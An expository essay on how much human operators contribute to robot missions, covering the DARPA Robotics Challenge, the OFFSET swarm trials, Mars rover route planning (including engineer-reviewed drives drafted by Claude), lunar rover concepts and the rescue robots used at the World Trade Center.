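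A takeover could also do damage. In a cave run outside the experiment, the operators lost confidence in the robots' driving and took control, and "we caused the robots to roll over and damage hardware". This account was recalled in an interview, and there is no count of how often this happened or way to tell whether the robots would have got through by themselves. In an opposite case from the same interviews, an operator watched an unassisted Spot walk into grass and fall, and thought he might have prevented it.

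After watching the robots work alone, the operators said they trusted the robots more and would intervene less. One had expected the robots to run out of time on the routes they chose, but they finished in time. He recommended that new operators begin by watching an unassisted run. This is easy to arrange and seems sensible, although a novice who watched only one mission would learn very different things from the one with 16 finds and the one with seven.

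### The DARPA Robotics Challenge

The CSIRO robots mostly had to move and look. DARPA's earlier Robotics Challenge, which ran from 2013 to 2015, also required robots to use their hands, and people had to do much more of the work. The tasks simulated a disaster at an industrial plant and included driving a car, getting out of it, opening a door, turning a valve, cutting through a wall with a drill and climbing stairs. Many of the robots were humanoids. In the first round, the Trials of December 2013, the robots relied heavily on human steering and tethers caught them when they fell, according to Robohub's *Don't be fooled by robots falling down at DARPA Robotics Challenge*.

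Twenty-three teams competed in the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals in California in June 2015, with an hour for eight tasks. DARPA deliberately restricted communications. A low-bandwidth link was always available, but the high-bandwidth link worked only from time to time. An operator who needed a detailed view of the scene might therefore lose time waiting for it.

Many robots fell at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and videos of the falls became far better known than the reasons for them. *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, collected the teams' own accounts. Operators on all of the top six teams made major errors, each leading to a fall, a reset, a long delay or a failed task. Atkeson and colleagues concluded that hurrying caused trouble by affecting the people, and found no evidence for the theory that robots fell because they moved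 too fast.

*NimbRo Rescue* (2018) describes problems in the second run of the team that finished fourth. An operator triggered the wrong motion, and the interface had no safeguard against dangerous commands. The robot also became tangled in debris, a situation the crew had never practised, and its motors overheated while they tried to free it. The Robot Report counted nine people controlling this one robot during different tasks, so a lack of people did not cause the operator's mistake.

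Atkeson and colleagues came to regard operators as the main source of both the robots' successes and their failures, and better interaction between people and robots as the cheapest way to improve. When operators issue most of the commands, they will almost inevitably be the main source of both, so the list of errors does not show that the robots would have done better with less human input. Teams also gave their accounts voluntarily, and several of the paper's writers belonged to a team in the competition. Three leading teams found software bugs that had survived extensive testing, and one of these helped cause a fall on the stairs.

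The team's own robot, a humanoid called Warner, did not fall in either run. The team had prioritized completing tasks over speed, and finished its first run with about 30 seconds to spare. It had also written software that estimated the forces between the robot and its surroundings and froze the robot when it seemed to be pushing itself off balance. During the drill task, Warner began to push itself off balance. The software froze it, and the operator manually moved it back to a stable position. In a rehearsal, the same kind of check kept both feet on the ground when the robot caught on a door frame.

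Freezing gives the operator time to think before a takeover, but a humanoid in mid-step may have no stable position to freeze in. No two-legged robot that fell in the Finals got up. Atkeson and colleagues argue that a robot that needs people to rescue it is useless in a disaster. They judge that only two of the teams that attempted every task, one of them their own, would have been useful in a real disaster.

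Norton, Ober and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals*, recorded task attempts, times and critical incidents, and correlated these with how each team's operators worked. Teams did better when they balanced what the operator did against what the robot could do, and when their displays combined data from several sensors and offered more than one frame of reference, such as the robot's own and a fixed one. The finding about displays agrees with the laboratory results for combined map and video displays. Boston Engineering (2022), in a report by members of the same research group, adds operator training and simulating a movement before the robot makes it. These are correlations among teams that also differed in their robots and in how much they had practised, and a team with better displays was probably better prepared in other ways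 too.

Operators' poor awareness of the robot's surroundings has continued to cause accidents in later competitions. *Team Northeastern's Approach to ANA XPRIZE Avatar Final Testing* (2023) describes another team's robot that flipped over because its operator reversed without knowing there were boulders behind it.

### Turning a valve together

The second-place team in 2015 came from the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) in Florida, where Matthew Johnson and others had developed coactive design. In this approach, designers ask, for each step of a task, who could do it, who could help, and what the two would need from each other for the help to work. These needs are of three kinds: each partner has to be able to observe what the other is doing, predict what it will do next, and direct it when necessary.

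In the valve task at the Finals, the robot first had to find the valve. Its sensors measured the shape of everything in front of it, but a person is better at recognising which shape is the valve. In IHMC's system, a person guided this step by matching the sensor data to a known object. This requires a display of the sensor data and a robot that can use the person's answer.

Next, the robot reaches for the wheel. It is much better than the operator at working out how to move a dozen joints at once, but the operator may notice that the planned movement would knock the hand against a pipe. The operator can help only if the screen shows the movement before it happens and there is some way to shift the hand without taking over every joint. As the robot turns the wheel, it can measure the force on its hand, while the operator can see whether the wheel is turning or the fingers are slipping. If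 they are slipping, the operator might choose another grip and let the robot continue.

The analysis also identifies steps that only one partner can do, where a failure has no backup. IHMC's weak point was the first step, locating objects. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026), which recounts the team's history, explains that relying on people for this step slowed the runs because the robot had to wait through several communications blackouts. If the robot could propose a location itself, it would have to wait only when the operator needed to correct it.

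IHMC's second place is weak evidence for its method, since the teams differed in too many ways. It is also unclear how much the operator and robot shared the work. The Robot Report described the approach as a sliding scale of autonomy, in which a person took control when the robot could not proceed on its own. The 2026 history calls the same performance "scrupulous direct teleoperation".

### One commander and a hundred robots

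DARPA's OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) programme paid two groups to build swarms that a single person could direct through a town. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes one of these swarms, whose developers wanted one operator to command more than 150 vehicles. The other group measured how the work affected the operator. Based on exercises at the US Army's Fort Campbell in November 2021, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that a single person can do so.

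The "swarm commander" worked in a building with no view of the vehicles, wearing a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town. He started parts of the team's prepared plan or called a tactic, such as surveying the outside of a building, much as an operator calls a play. He did not steer the vehicles. Software chose suitable ones nearby, and each planned its own route. Drones with low batteries flew home automatically. Because the commander dealt with groups, the fan-out formula did not limit him directly. The vehicles still got in each other's way, particularly just after a mass launch, and he sometimes had to nudge them apart.

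Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and voice, along with the noise in the room. Every five seconds, software turned these into a workload score from 0 to 100, with 60 or more counting as overload. Across 12 shifts and two commanders, 377 of 12,181 scores (about 3%) indicated overload. The longest continuous period of overload lasted 4 minutes 15 seconds.

Overload depended on more than the number of robots. The highest rate, about 9% of scores, came from a session with 26 simulated vehicles, held in a hotel conference room because of rain. The longest spell of overload came while the radio network was failing and the team was trying to run 30 simulated vehicles. One commander said that he felt "red lined" when he could not trust the software to choose vehicles and had to pick them one by one. The software could not reliably distinguish real drones from simulated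 ones, and launching a real one by mistake might have endangered people on the ground.

At about 13:31 on the windiest day, some older drones began to fall almost as soon as they had launched. The commander's display was receiving no position reports, and he could not start ordering the drones home until 13:37. In another shift, the reports were at least half a minute old. "We were flying blind," a commander said. Such failures are worse with large numbers of drones, because nobody can take over and steer 80 of them by hand.

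The headline number also needs qualification. On 16 November, one commander sent out 103 different vehicles during a shift, but the team had only 91 physical vehicles ready, so at least 12 were simulated. On the day the team set out 140 physical vehicles, two commanders shared the work.

The commander also had help from a crew. Safety spotters watched the vehicles, other people changed batteries, and someone else set up the software that assigned vehicles to tactics. An experimenter relayed radio messages. At times another member of the team decided which plan or tactic to use, and the commander carried out the request. Both commanders had helped to develop the system and used it for several hours every week. The trial therefore shows that one expert, supported by a crew, can handle the controls for a swarm of this size. A fire service deciding how many people to send would need to include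 the crew.

The workload figure is inexact, partly because some of the data were missing. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues could not measure visual workload, which one commander considered his heaviest burden. They used an average from a model of a person supervising a single aircraft instead. The noise meter kept failing, and they replaced its missing readings with random values around the average. Stress also seems to have raised some scores. On 16 November, 16% of the scores were in the overload range while important visitors were watching, compared with 5% afterwards.

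A low workload does not show that the commander was supervising well. Adams and colleagues report that the missions succeeded, but they do not score them as SubT did or compare the results with those of two commanders or none. Nobody had to decide whether a blurred shape was a helmet, the kind of task that occupied the operators in Brisbane, because the objects in the town carried printed markers that a camera could identify from a list. One of the Brisbane operators thought that four robots would be the limit for a half-hour search on a course of that size. His limit is compatible with the number of robots used in the town, because he had to check each find and help robots through narrow gaps.

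In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, Adams connects the result to delivery drone fleets. Delivery might suit this kind of supervision better than combat, since the routes repeat and nobody is trying to disable the vehicles. But a company would employ operators who had not written the software, and it would want to spend less on spotters.

### What better autonomy has changed

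Robots can now do by themselves some of what took a team of people in 2015. IHMC's Atlas needed up to an hour of close human control for its eight tasks. By 2026, according to the team's history, its newer humanoid, Alex, could go through doors and sort objects between several stations automatically, in tens of seconds, with little attention from an operator. There is now little reason for an operator to steer a robot continuously through tasks like these.

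The IHMC work does not change the Brisbane result, because it does not compare the same tasks with and without an operator. A team's own demonstration is also an easier test than a competition. Atkeson and colleagues recall behaviours that worked perfectly in their laboratory but failed in a supposedly identical set-up at a DARPA site. Another team had trouble because a drill bit was slightly longer than the one it had practised with.

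The Brisbane missions suggest that better software could add finds in missions like the one with seven, by recognising that a robot has stopped making progress and sending it, or another robot, a different way. It could not have added any on the easiest pair of missions, where the robots alone found all 16 objects, four minutes sooner than with an operator. If software resolved enough of these blockages, the operator's average contribution would shrink towards zero, and the remaining blockages would be rarer and stranger. A new trial would then need many more than six pairs to detect any benefit from an operator.

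## The record of planetary rovers

At the Brisbane site, an operator could get a stuck robot moving again with a few seconds of steering. A Mars rover's operators learn that it is stuck only when its next data arrive, and they can't help until they send the next plan. They have to settle in advance what the rover may decide for itself and when it should stop. NASA has planned drives on Mars this way since the late 1990s, so the record contains rare failures that researchers could not stage in a trial. But it is much better evidence of what planners do than of how much they add, because nobody has sent a second rover over the same ground without planners, and most accounts come from the engineers who run the rovers.

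### One planning cycle on Mars

A cycle starts when data from the previous one reach Earth, including images of the ground ahead and readings of the rover's position, tilt and wheel slip. The science team uses the data to choose goals, such as a rock to examine or an outcrop to reach. Engineers called rover planners then work out how to get there. Lamarre and Kelly (2024), in *The Importance of Adaptive Decision-Making for Autonomous Long-Range Planetary Surface Mobility*, describe planning on two scales. People study detailed images from orbit to draft several candidates for the long-range route, which can run for kilometres. They plan the next drive by judging the ground from the rover's images and measurements.

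The planners send limits along with the waypoints. They mark keep-out zones and set maximum values for driving time, motor current, suspension angle and slip. Slip is the share of wheel movement that produces no progress, so a rover with 50% slip moves 5 metres when its wheels turn far enough for 10. A rover that exceeds a limit stops and waits for people to decide what to do.

Engineers then run the commands through a simulation of the rover to look for errors and predict hazards. They transmit the plan, and the rover carries it out before anyone on Earth sees the result. If the rover stops after 20 metres, the planners learn this from the next batch of data and start again from there.

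The operators' choices matter even when the rover does nearly all the steering. On 19 June 2025, Perseverance drove 411.7 metres, a record for one Martian day, or sol, and steered itself for 403 of them. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) explains how its operators made time for such a long drive. They had the rover start as soon as its motors were warm, and used the tilt of the ground to work out how late it could drive before the Sun shone into its cameras. They also timed a check of its heading against the Sun so that it would not have to stop and wait for the Sun to sink lower.

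Software on Perseverance now also adjusts the day's timetable. Until October 2023, the ground team fixed the time of each activity, so the rover could sit idle when one finished early. Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026), in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*, report that an onboard planner has since cut this idle time significantly by responding to actual conditions and activity durations. Scientific productivity rose by more than 10%, according to Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet boosted rover’s* (2026). Development began in 2016, and Waldram (2025), in *Rollout of the Simple Planner*, describes how the team adopted more autonomous versions step by step.

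### How Perseverance finds a path

Perseverance's AutoNav software starts with pairs of images from cameras mounted side by side. A nearby rock shifts more between the left and right images than a distant one, so the software can calculate how far away each point is and build a map of the ground's height. Verma, the mission's chief engineer for robotic operations, described a drive in September 2021 in which the rover built this map over the first 8 metres and AutoNav then drove the remaining 167.

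The software looks up to 15 metres ahead, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead* (2025). It lists possible paths and ranks them, accounting for the terrain and the zones people have marked. A program called Approximate Clearance Evaluation (ACE) then checks the best-ranked paths for safety. *Machine Learning for Mars Exploration* (Momennasab, 2021) explains that ACE estimates the highest and lowest position each wheel could take on the ground and tests the path against the worst combination.

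Suppose a path would take the rover over a rock, with its wheels on either side, and the body would clear the rock on level ground. If the wheels might drop into dips beside the rock, the body could hit the rock, so ACE rejects the path and tries the next one. ACE therefore sometimes rejects a path that would have been safe. If none of the best-ranked paths passes, the program has to work through the rest of the list, which takes a lot of computing time.

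Perseverance can do these calculations while its wheels are turning. JPL's *NASA’s Self-Driving Perseverance Mars Rover Takes the Wheel* puts its possible top speed at 120 metres an hour, compared with about 20 for Curiosity, an older rover with an earlier version of AutoNav.

Human planners and the AutoNav system both shaped Perseverance's route across Snowdrift Peak, a boulder field it crossed in 2023. Planners drew a straight route of 520 metres with stops at two boulders. Universe Today's *NASA's Perseverance Rover is Setting Records on Mars* reports that the rover drove 759 metres, with AutoNav directing much of the extra distance to avoid hazards that were invisible from orbit. JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA’s Perseverance Do More Science on Mars* (2023) estimates that earlier rovers would have needed about three times as long.

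Planners also choose routes to suit the software. Early in the mission, they could have sent the rover on a kilometre-long drive through a rugged area called Séítah. They chose a route around it that was twice as long because they expected the rover to finish it sooner using AutoNav. Lamarre and Kelly attribute the planners' confidence to earlier drives on similar ground. AutoNav could steer the rover along either route, but it could not have compared them because its view extends only a few metres ahead.

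### What "90% autonomous" counts

By December 2025, Perseverance had driven 42.3 kilometres. On 11 October 2026, it passed Opportunity's total of about 45 kilometres and set the distance record for any vehicle on another world, according to NASA (2026). JPL says the rover drove more than 90% of the journey up to late 2025 autonomously. Maimone and colleagues give the same figure, but their own breakdown by driving mode gives a lower one.

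| Driving mode | What the rover does | Distance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid all | Steers around obstacles and keep-out zones | 31,857 m | 75.3% |
| Guarded | Checks the ground and stops at an obstacle | 257 m | 0.6% |
| Unguarded | Follows the path from Earth | 9,911 m | 23.4% |

Maimone and colleagues do not explain the gap between 75% and 90%. A likely reason is that the rover can analyse the ground while following a path sent from Earth, and the higher figure may include such stretches. *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2023) gives an earlier figure that fits this explanation. It states that AutoNav had been "used to evaluate" 88% of the first 17.7 kilometres, which does not necessarily mean that AutoNav steered the rover over all of that distance.

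Neither percentage measures how much of the mission's work is autonomous. The drives in the table took about 467 hours in total, around 1% of the time since landing. Measuring by distance also gives most weight to open ground, where the rover travels far with little trouble. For two months in 2024, AutoNav could not drive because the slopes exceeded the 16-degree limit engineers had set or the rocks were too dense. Engineers formed a special team, raised the limit after running simulations, and rewrote parts of the software. This work made later autonomous driving possible, though it added no distance itself.

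The robotic arm requires much closer human attention. In February 2025, scientists wanted to hold an instrument over the powder around a fresh drill hole. The instrument could no longer focus itself, so the arm had to place it within about half a millimetre of the right height, over a cone of loose powder beside a deep hole. To flatten the powder, engineers commanded two touches with a contact sensor, a plate designed to find the surface of a rock. They studied new photographs and marked an area around the hole that scientists could not target. It took six sols from drilling to measurement.

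People also decide which risks are worth taking. In March 2025, the planners noticed that a rock called Great Mountain was more uneven than their drilling guidelines allowed. The team tried to drill it anyway because the scientists were very interested in it, but the drill's supports slipped and the attempt failed. In July, the scientists asked to drill a small rock that seemed likely to turn under the drill. The engineers debated whether this could damage the hardware and concluded that the worst likely outcome was an automatic stop. The rock moved and the arm stopped, but by then the drill had exposed enough fresh rock to study. In both cases, the teams had to weigh the value of a particular rock against days of lost work, so safety limits alone could not have settled the choice.

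Perseverance depends on people on Earth. Its operations stopped for twelve days in January 2025, when wildfires closed the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). The robotic operations team, which has had up to 60 engineers, lost 25 between September 2024 and December 2025 to layoffs, budget cuts and other causes, and JPL replaced only 40% of them. Maimone and colleagues still describe the period as very productive, although after the fires the remaining staff took on extra shifts and longer-term work slowed. Autonomy may have helped the smaller team keep up, but the team's own account is not enough to separate that effect from the effect of staff working harder.

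### Sand, slip and getting free

AutoNav checks clearance using the shape of the ground, so it can classify soft sand as safe. In April 2005, the Opportunity rover drove into a low ripple of sand that its team later named Purgatory. Its wheels kept turning after the rover stopped making progress, and they dug into the sand. Engineers at JPL reproduced the situation with a test rover in a bed of similar material, then commanded Opportunity to make small movements, examining the result of each before sending more commands. The rover took 39 sols to get free.

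The team needed time, a copy of the rover and the freedom to try things no plan had covered. It did not need quick reactions, because the rover could safely wait. Software could have helped most by detecting the slip early and stopping the wheels, which would have made the rescue shorter or unnecessary.

Perseverance can measure how much its wheels slip. Its visual odometry, which it has used for over 99% of its driving, tracks features such as pebbles from one image to the next and calculates how far the rover has moved. If the wheels have turned far enough to cover one metre but the images show 40 centimetres of movement, the slip is 60%. The rover can stop if the slip exceeds its limit, but people then have to find a better route.

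In the autumn of 2024, planners sent Perseverance up a hill called Summerland Trail, on the rim of Jezero Crater. They expected an easy climb because the slope was moderate and the ground looked like terrain that earlier drives had crossed safely. But the ground was so loose that drive after drive ended in an automatic stop. The planners noticed rocks showing through on the northern side and guessed that it would be less slippery there. They drove the rover backwards across the slope to that side, and it eventually reached the top.

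A few weeks later, the slip-checking software itself ended two drives on a 75-metre stretch where the ground was so featureless that visual odometry often found nothing to track. Visual odometry failed 34 times there, 42% of its failures in the mission up to December 2025. For the next drive, planners turned off the standard response to such failures and required only one successful measurement every 20 metres. The ground had been firm so far, and they knew from the rover's design specifications that it could still free itself after 20 metres of turning its wheels without moving. Tracking was unreliable for the first 26 metres and then returned to normal.

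The software could not have safely relaxed its own rule without knowing why the rule existed and why it mattered less on that hill. But human planners also led rovers into trouble. People had chosen the routes into Purgatory and up Summerland Trail. Curiosity's planners steered towards softer ground because sharp rocks were damaging the wheels, and the rover then slipped so badly in a sandy valley that it spent several sols going back. Lamarre and Kelly report that the team decided to avoid large fields of ripples after that. The record is better evidence of planners' skill at recovering from mistakes and learning from them than of their foresight.

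### Science decisions on board

Scientists have also let rovers choose some targets for study. Opportunity's software could pick out rocks for more photographs during long drives. Engineers developed this into a system called AEGIS, which chose targets for a laser instrument on Curiosity and is also on Perseverance. AEGIS finds rocks in an image and compares features such as brightness, size and shape with a description people set in advance. It then aims the instrument at the best match without waiting for someone on Earth to see the picture.

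Perseverance also chooses which points on a rock to measure for longer, based on what the rock contains. Its PIXL instrument scans a fingernail-sized patch of rock with X-rays, usually overnight, and measures the elements at each point. A common scan measures 2,337 points for 10 seconds each and takes about 10 hours. Longer measurements are more precise, but another 30 seconds at every point would add more than 19 hours. Scientists cannot pick the best points beforehand because they do not know where the interesting grains are.

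Lawson, Kizovski and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling with PIXL on the Mars Perseverance Rover*, describe how the software decides. It reduces each X-ray reading to 22 numbers, most of which stand for the strength of the signal from one element. Scientists have already written rules, each of which is a pattern of 22 weights. The software compares the reading *ψ* with a rule *w* by calculating

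(*w* · *ψ*) / (|*w*| |*ψ*|)

and takes a longer measurement if the result is above a threshold. The top of the fraction multiplies each weight by the matching number in the reading and adds up the products. The bottom removes the effect of overall strength, so only the proportions count. With two elements instead of 22, a rule of (2, 1) describes a grain with twice as much signal from one element as from the other. A reading of (4, 2) has exactly those proportions and scores 1. A reading of (1, 2) scores 4/5, or 0.8, and would not pass a threshold of 0.95.

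When a point passes, PIXL measures it for another 30 seconds. This quadruples the total measuring time and halves the relative noise, since precision improves with the square root of time. The standard scan allows 45 of these extra measurements, or 22.5 minutes in total. Lawson and colleagues test new rules on old Martian data in a simulation that exactly reproduces the instrument's behaviour, and choose those that find many of the right grains with few false alarms.

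This is a sensible decision to delegate because a mistake can do only limited harm. A false alarm wastes 30 seconds, and even a badly written rule cannot use more than the time allowed. Missing a rare grain is worse, since the rover may never return to that rock, but without the software most such grains would have received only the short measurement anyway. The scientists also still decide what counts as interesting. PIXL's software applies their rules to points they have not seen, and cannot single out an unfamiliar mineral unless it happens to fit one of those rules.

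### Two drives that Claude planned

AutoNav and PIXL made their decisions on Mars, while Claude did part of the planners' work on Earth by setting the waypoints for the drives of 8 December 2025 (210 metres) and 10 December 2025 (246 metres).

JPL's engineers first gave Claude data and guidance from their years of driving the rover. Claude then studied images from an orbiting camera and data on the slope of the ground, and identified features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples. It built each route from ten-metre segments, criticised its own draft and revised it, according to Anthropic. It also wrote the commands in the rover's own programming language. The engineers ran these commands through JPL's simulation, checking more than 500,000 variables, and reviewed the route before sending it.

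The engineers made only small changes to Claude's route, including splitting it more precisely at the narrow corridor between sand ripples. NASA nevertheless describes the route as made "without the input of human route planners", and states that the AI used the same imagery and data as human planners. Anthropic's account is hard to reconcile with this, because it says the engineers used ground-level images that Claude had not seen to correct the corridor. Software drafted the plan, while people prepared the information, reviewed the result and made the final decision.

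The rover came through both drives safely, but two drives are limited evidence about the quality of Claude's planning, and neither organisation published a human planner's route for comparison. NASA's animation of the second drive shows the rover evaluating alternative paths as it went, so its own software could have steered around a rock that Claude had overlooked. The engineers estimate that using Claude this way will halve route-planning time. Anthropic published that estimate and has an interest in it because it sells the model. It is also unclear whether the estimate includes the time spent preparing Claude's instructions and checking its work.

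Anthropic counts less time spent on training as another benefit. Bainbridge would have seen a risk in this, since planners who only review routes may lose the skill they need to spot a bad one. The reviewers improved the plan at the corridor because they had more information than Claude and their own experience. Giving Claude the ground-level images should produce better routes, but it would also reduce the extra information that helps reviewers catch errors. A mission could guard against this by having planners draw some routes themselves before they look at the software's version.

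It is unclear how far the mission has developed the idea since. Loupia (2026), in *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars*, reported in August that NASA was testing an AI tool for preparing the rover's routes, though this report may refer to the December drives.

### The Moon and the 2,000-kilometre drive

Operators can supervise a rover much more closely on the Moon, where a command and its result are usually seconds apart. VIPER's drivers can look at new images before each move of about 4.5 metres. The rover therefore needs to make fewer decisions itself, and people can intervene in time to affect the outcome. Trading speed for care in this way is reasonable for a short trip near one landing site.

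It would not work for Endurance, a proposed rover that would cross about 2,000 kilometres of the Moon's far side. *Final Report of the Endurance Science Workshop 2023* (Keane, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a rover that would collect up to 100 kilograms of rock and soil from 12 sites and deliver them to astronauts near the south pole. It would have a top speed of one kilometre an hour and four years to finish, including more than a year in reserve. With one year set aside, it would have to average about 1.8 kilometres a day, more than four times Perseverance's longest drive in a Martian day.

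The driving would take only 83 days at top speed. The rover's total waiting time depends on how often it has to stop for people. Suppose each stop lasts five minutes, during which images reach Earth through a relay satellite, a driver studies them and a new command goes back.

| Distance between stops | Number of stops | Total time stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 m | 444,000 | 4.2 years |
| 20 m | 100,000 | 347 days |
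| 100 m | 20,000 | 69 days |

With VIPER's spacing, the stops alone would take longer than the whole mission. With 100 metres between stops, about the usual maximum between waypoints on Mars, they would fit easily, provided that drivers were on duty day and night. The rover could therefore still depend on people, but it would have to cross 100 metres or more of unfamiliar ground reliably and seldom get into the kind of trouble that took weeks to resolve at Purgatory. The reserve could absorb a few delays of 39 days, but ten would take more than a year.

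### How much more a rover should decide

One of the main arguments for giving rovers more autonomy is that they lose time under the current system. Lamarre and Kelly cite a study of three of Curiosity's science campaigns in which 48% of sols contributed little to the mission's goals, and an estimate of nearly 50% for Perseverance's first three campaigns. Waiting for instructions did not cause all of these losses, but early field experiments suggest that more onboard autonomy would reduce them considerably. The gain of more than 10% from Perseverance's onboard planner also supports this, and it came from better timing alone.

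The argument for autonomy is stronger for more distant worlds. Ono, Selva and colleagues (2026), in *Planetary Exploration 3.0*, point out that NASA learned to explore Mars through 22 missions, each building on earlier ones. Reaching Saturn's moons takes about ten years, so the same approach there would take centuries. They propose spacecraft that adapt after arrival, forming and testing scientific ideas on board and changing their own functions through software. Controllers on Earth could not manage so many possible configurations over a slow, intermittent link.

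Rover autonomy has so far depended heavily on what people already knew, which is a difficulty for this proposal. PIXL's rules come from earlier scans of Martian rock, and engineers spent years adjusting AutoNav's limits to Martian slopes. Lamarre and Kelly note that most research on off-road navigation assumes some prior knowledge of the terrain, which nobody has for the surface of an icy moon. A rover there would have to learn from its own drives which ground is safe. Even on Mars, Perseverance's first attempt to collect a rock sample failed because the rock crumbled to powder.

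The case for continued human planning rests on these surprises and on a mission having only one rover. Spirit, Opportunity's twin, drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never left it. Planners can connect a new problem with a design document, a sandbox test or a drive from years before, and they can decide that a goal is no longer worth the risk. In one sandy area on the crater rim, Perseverance's slip exceeded 94%, and the scientists gave up on the bedrock they had hoped to reach. An onboard system could be programmed to turn back at a given slip, but it would need a way to weigh the value of that bedrock against everything else the rover might do.

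These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different decisions. The rover is well suited to moment-to-moment steering, timing and choosing which grain to measure, since people cannot see the situation in time and most mistakes do little harm. People are still well suited to setting goals and safety limits, and to handling recovery from unfamiliar trouble when the rover can wait for them. Rovers could then work longer between plans while people kept control of their goals.

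As a rover drives, its estimate of its position drifts, which makes the keep-out zones on its map less reliable. On 2 February 2026, after a 159-metre drive, Perseverance compared its own images with an orbital map and corrected its position without help. The processor that did the work has faulty memory, so Maimone and colleagues had the rover repeat the calculation and accept the answer only if two runs agreed. The first attempt failed and the next two matched. The team expects this ability to allow drives of a kilometre or more in a single plan.

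Better hardware could let planners leave more decisions to the rover. Lamarre and Kelly observe that today's rovers have no other way to move if their wheels get stuck, which discourages planners from trying unfamiliar ground. A rover with wheels on legs might climb out of a sand ripple by itself. Its planners could then let it choose its own route across one, because a wrong choice would delay the rover by an afternoon rather than end the mission.

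## The record of disaster robots

Disaster robots rarely have as much time as a rover stuck in sand, which can wait while engineers rehearse its escape on Earth. In September 2001, a crane clearing rubble at the World Trade Center opened three tunnels, and searchers had 20 minutes to explore them before the cranes started work again. A rescuer could have crawled in, but getting a safe-entry permit would have taken longer, so an operator sent in a robot. Most of what is known about such missions comes from case reports by the people who ran them.

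### Thirteen minutes in a twelve-hour shift

The World Trade Center response was the first known use of robots for urban search and rescue, the work of finding and freeing people trapped in damaged buildings. Robin Murphy's group from the University of South Florida was one of four robot teams there, and it kept the videotapes from the robots' cameras. Jenn Casper and Murphy used the tapes to study the operators, while Mark Micire measured the robots' performance. Murphy (2004) brings the findings together in *Trial by Fire*.

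Operators steered every robot by hand. The most useful machines were tracked vehicles the size of a shoebox, each on a tether that carried power and signals. Robots routinely went 5 to 20 metres into the rubble, whereas a camera on a pole reached about 2 metres. Between 11 and 21 September, crews took robots out on eight shifts but used them on only four, searching eight voids (gaps in the rubble). A robot spent an average of 6 minutes 44 seconds in a void.

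One of those shifts began at 7 p.m. on 18 September. A Virginia rescue team asked for robots to search a hollow steel beam in the remains of Tower 2. Two operators sent in one robot and then another, and each failed after about six and a half minutes. Colleagues fetched a spare from the convention centre four miles away and used its parts to repair both. The group then moved to another spot and waited, having spent 13 minutes searching in twelve hours.

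Software that drove the robot faster could have saved only part of those 13 minutes. Sturdier tracks and a robot that was ready on request would have helped more. Rescuers walked away several times because the robots took too long to set up. The crews then kept the robots switched on, and cut the time between a request to search a void and a picture from inside it to under two minutes.

Driving one small robot took two people. While the operator steered, a tether handler at the entrance pulled on the cable an average of 7.75 times per run to stop it tangling, and another 9.25 times to help the robot over an obstacle or deeper into the rubble. The handler pulled more than twice a minute, and over half of the pulls were interventions the operator could not have made from the controls.

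The robot in the three tunnels was a Solem, a larger wireless machine on a safety rope. When it flipped over, the crew righted it by pulling on the rope. Its radio link then cut in and out for 1 minute 40 seconds, and failed completely seven minutes into the run, as the robot was returning. The Solem could only stop when it lost its link, and it did so roughly 10 metres from the entrance. The rope broke when the crew tried to haul the robot out, and nobody recovered the machine. Software that retraced the last few metres might have restored the signal, though a robot reversing blindly through rubble could also have flipped over again.

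### What the operators missed

The tapes show how much trouble the operators had in seeing where the robot was and what was around it.

| Problem | Average on the tapes |
|---|---|
| Something blocked the camera | 18% of each run |
| Operator adjusted the headlights to no effect | About 10% of running time |
| Robot caught on rubble or in the wrong shape for the terrain | 8.9% of each run |
| Collision | One in every four runs |

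The headlight figure covers only the shoebox-sized robots. Their camera adjusted its brightness automatically, which cancelled out any change to the lights. Experienced operators knew this but kept adjusting the lights, telling the researchers they were trying to do "something, anything" to get a better view. Murphy attributes the time robots spent caught on rubble to missing sensors and poor displays. The operators had no side view and little sense of depth, so a robot could be trapped against an obstacle just outside the camera's view.

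The most serious error happened in the steel beam, where the robot's camera showed three sets of human remains: a torso, a head and a hand. Many members of the rescue teams watched the pictures repeatedly at the site but identified only the torso. Firefighters in Florida noticed the head and hand when they later reviewed the tape. Murphy concludes that unaided human perception may not be good enough for this work, especially when people are physically and mentally tired.

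Fatigue is a plausible cause, but the tape is not enough to distinguish it from the others. The firefighters in Florida were better rested, but they were also away from the pile and could take their time. The evidence had appeared on the screen, so finding it did not require a better camera position or better driving. Software that highlights unusual shapes or colours for a person to check might have helped. Nobody knows what was in the voids, so nobody can count how many other remains the crews missed.

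Murphy's Center for Robot-Assisted Search and Rescue (CRASAR) later judged that the robots had been physically good enough and that the interaction between people and robots most needed improvement (*Anniversary of 9/11 and human-robot interaction*, 2012). Keith Jones, a human factors researcher at Texas Tech University, also thought the robots had done well overall, but added that they "got stuck, a lot" (*Practice can make search-and-rescue robot operators more accurate*, 2011). These judgments are compatible because an inadequate display can contribute to a mobility problem, as when a robot gets wedged against a beam its operator could not see.

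### Two people looking through one robot

Murphy and Jennifer Burke later argued that one operator per robot is too few. Their paper *Up from the Rubble* draws on three disaster responses and nine realistic exercises, and reports that two operators working together are nine times more likely to find a victim than one alone. The comparison probably comes from the exercises, because organisers know where the victim is and can tell when a team has missed them.

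"Nine times more likely" could refer to probability or odds. If it refers to probability, single operators succeeded at most about 11% of the time, since no pair can do better than 100%. If it refers to odds, a rise in the success rate from 50% to 90% would qualify, because the odds would increase from 1:1 to 9:1. Either would be a large benefit, but a fire chief deciding whether to train a second operator would want to know which was meant.

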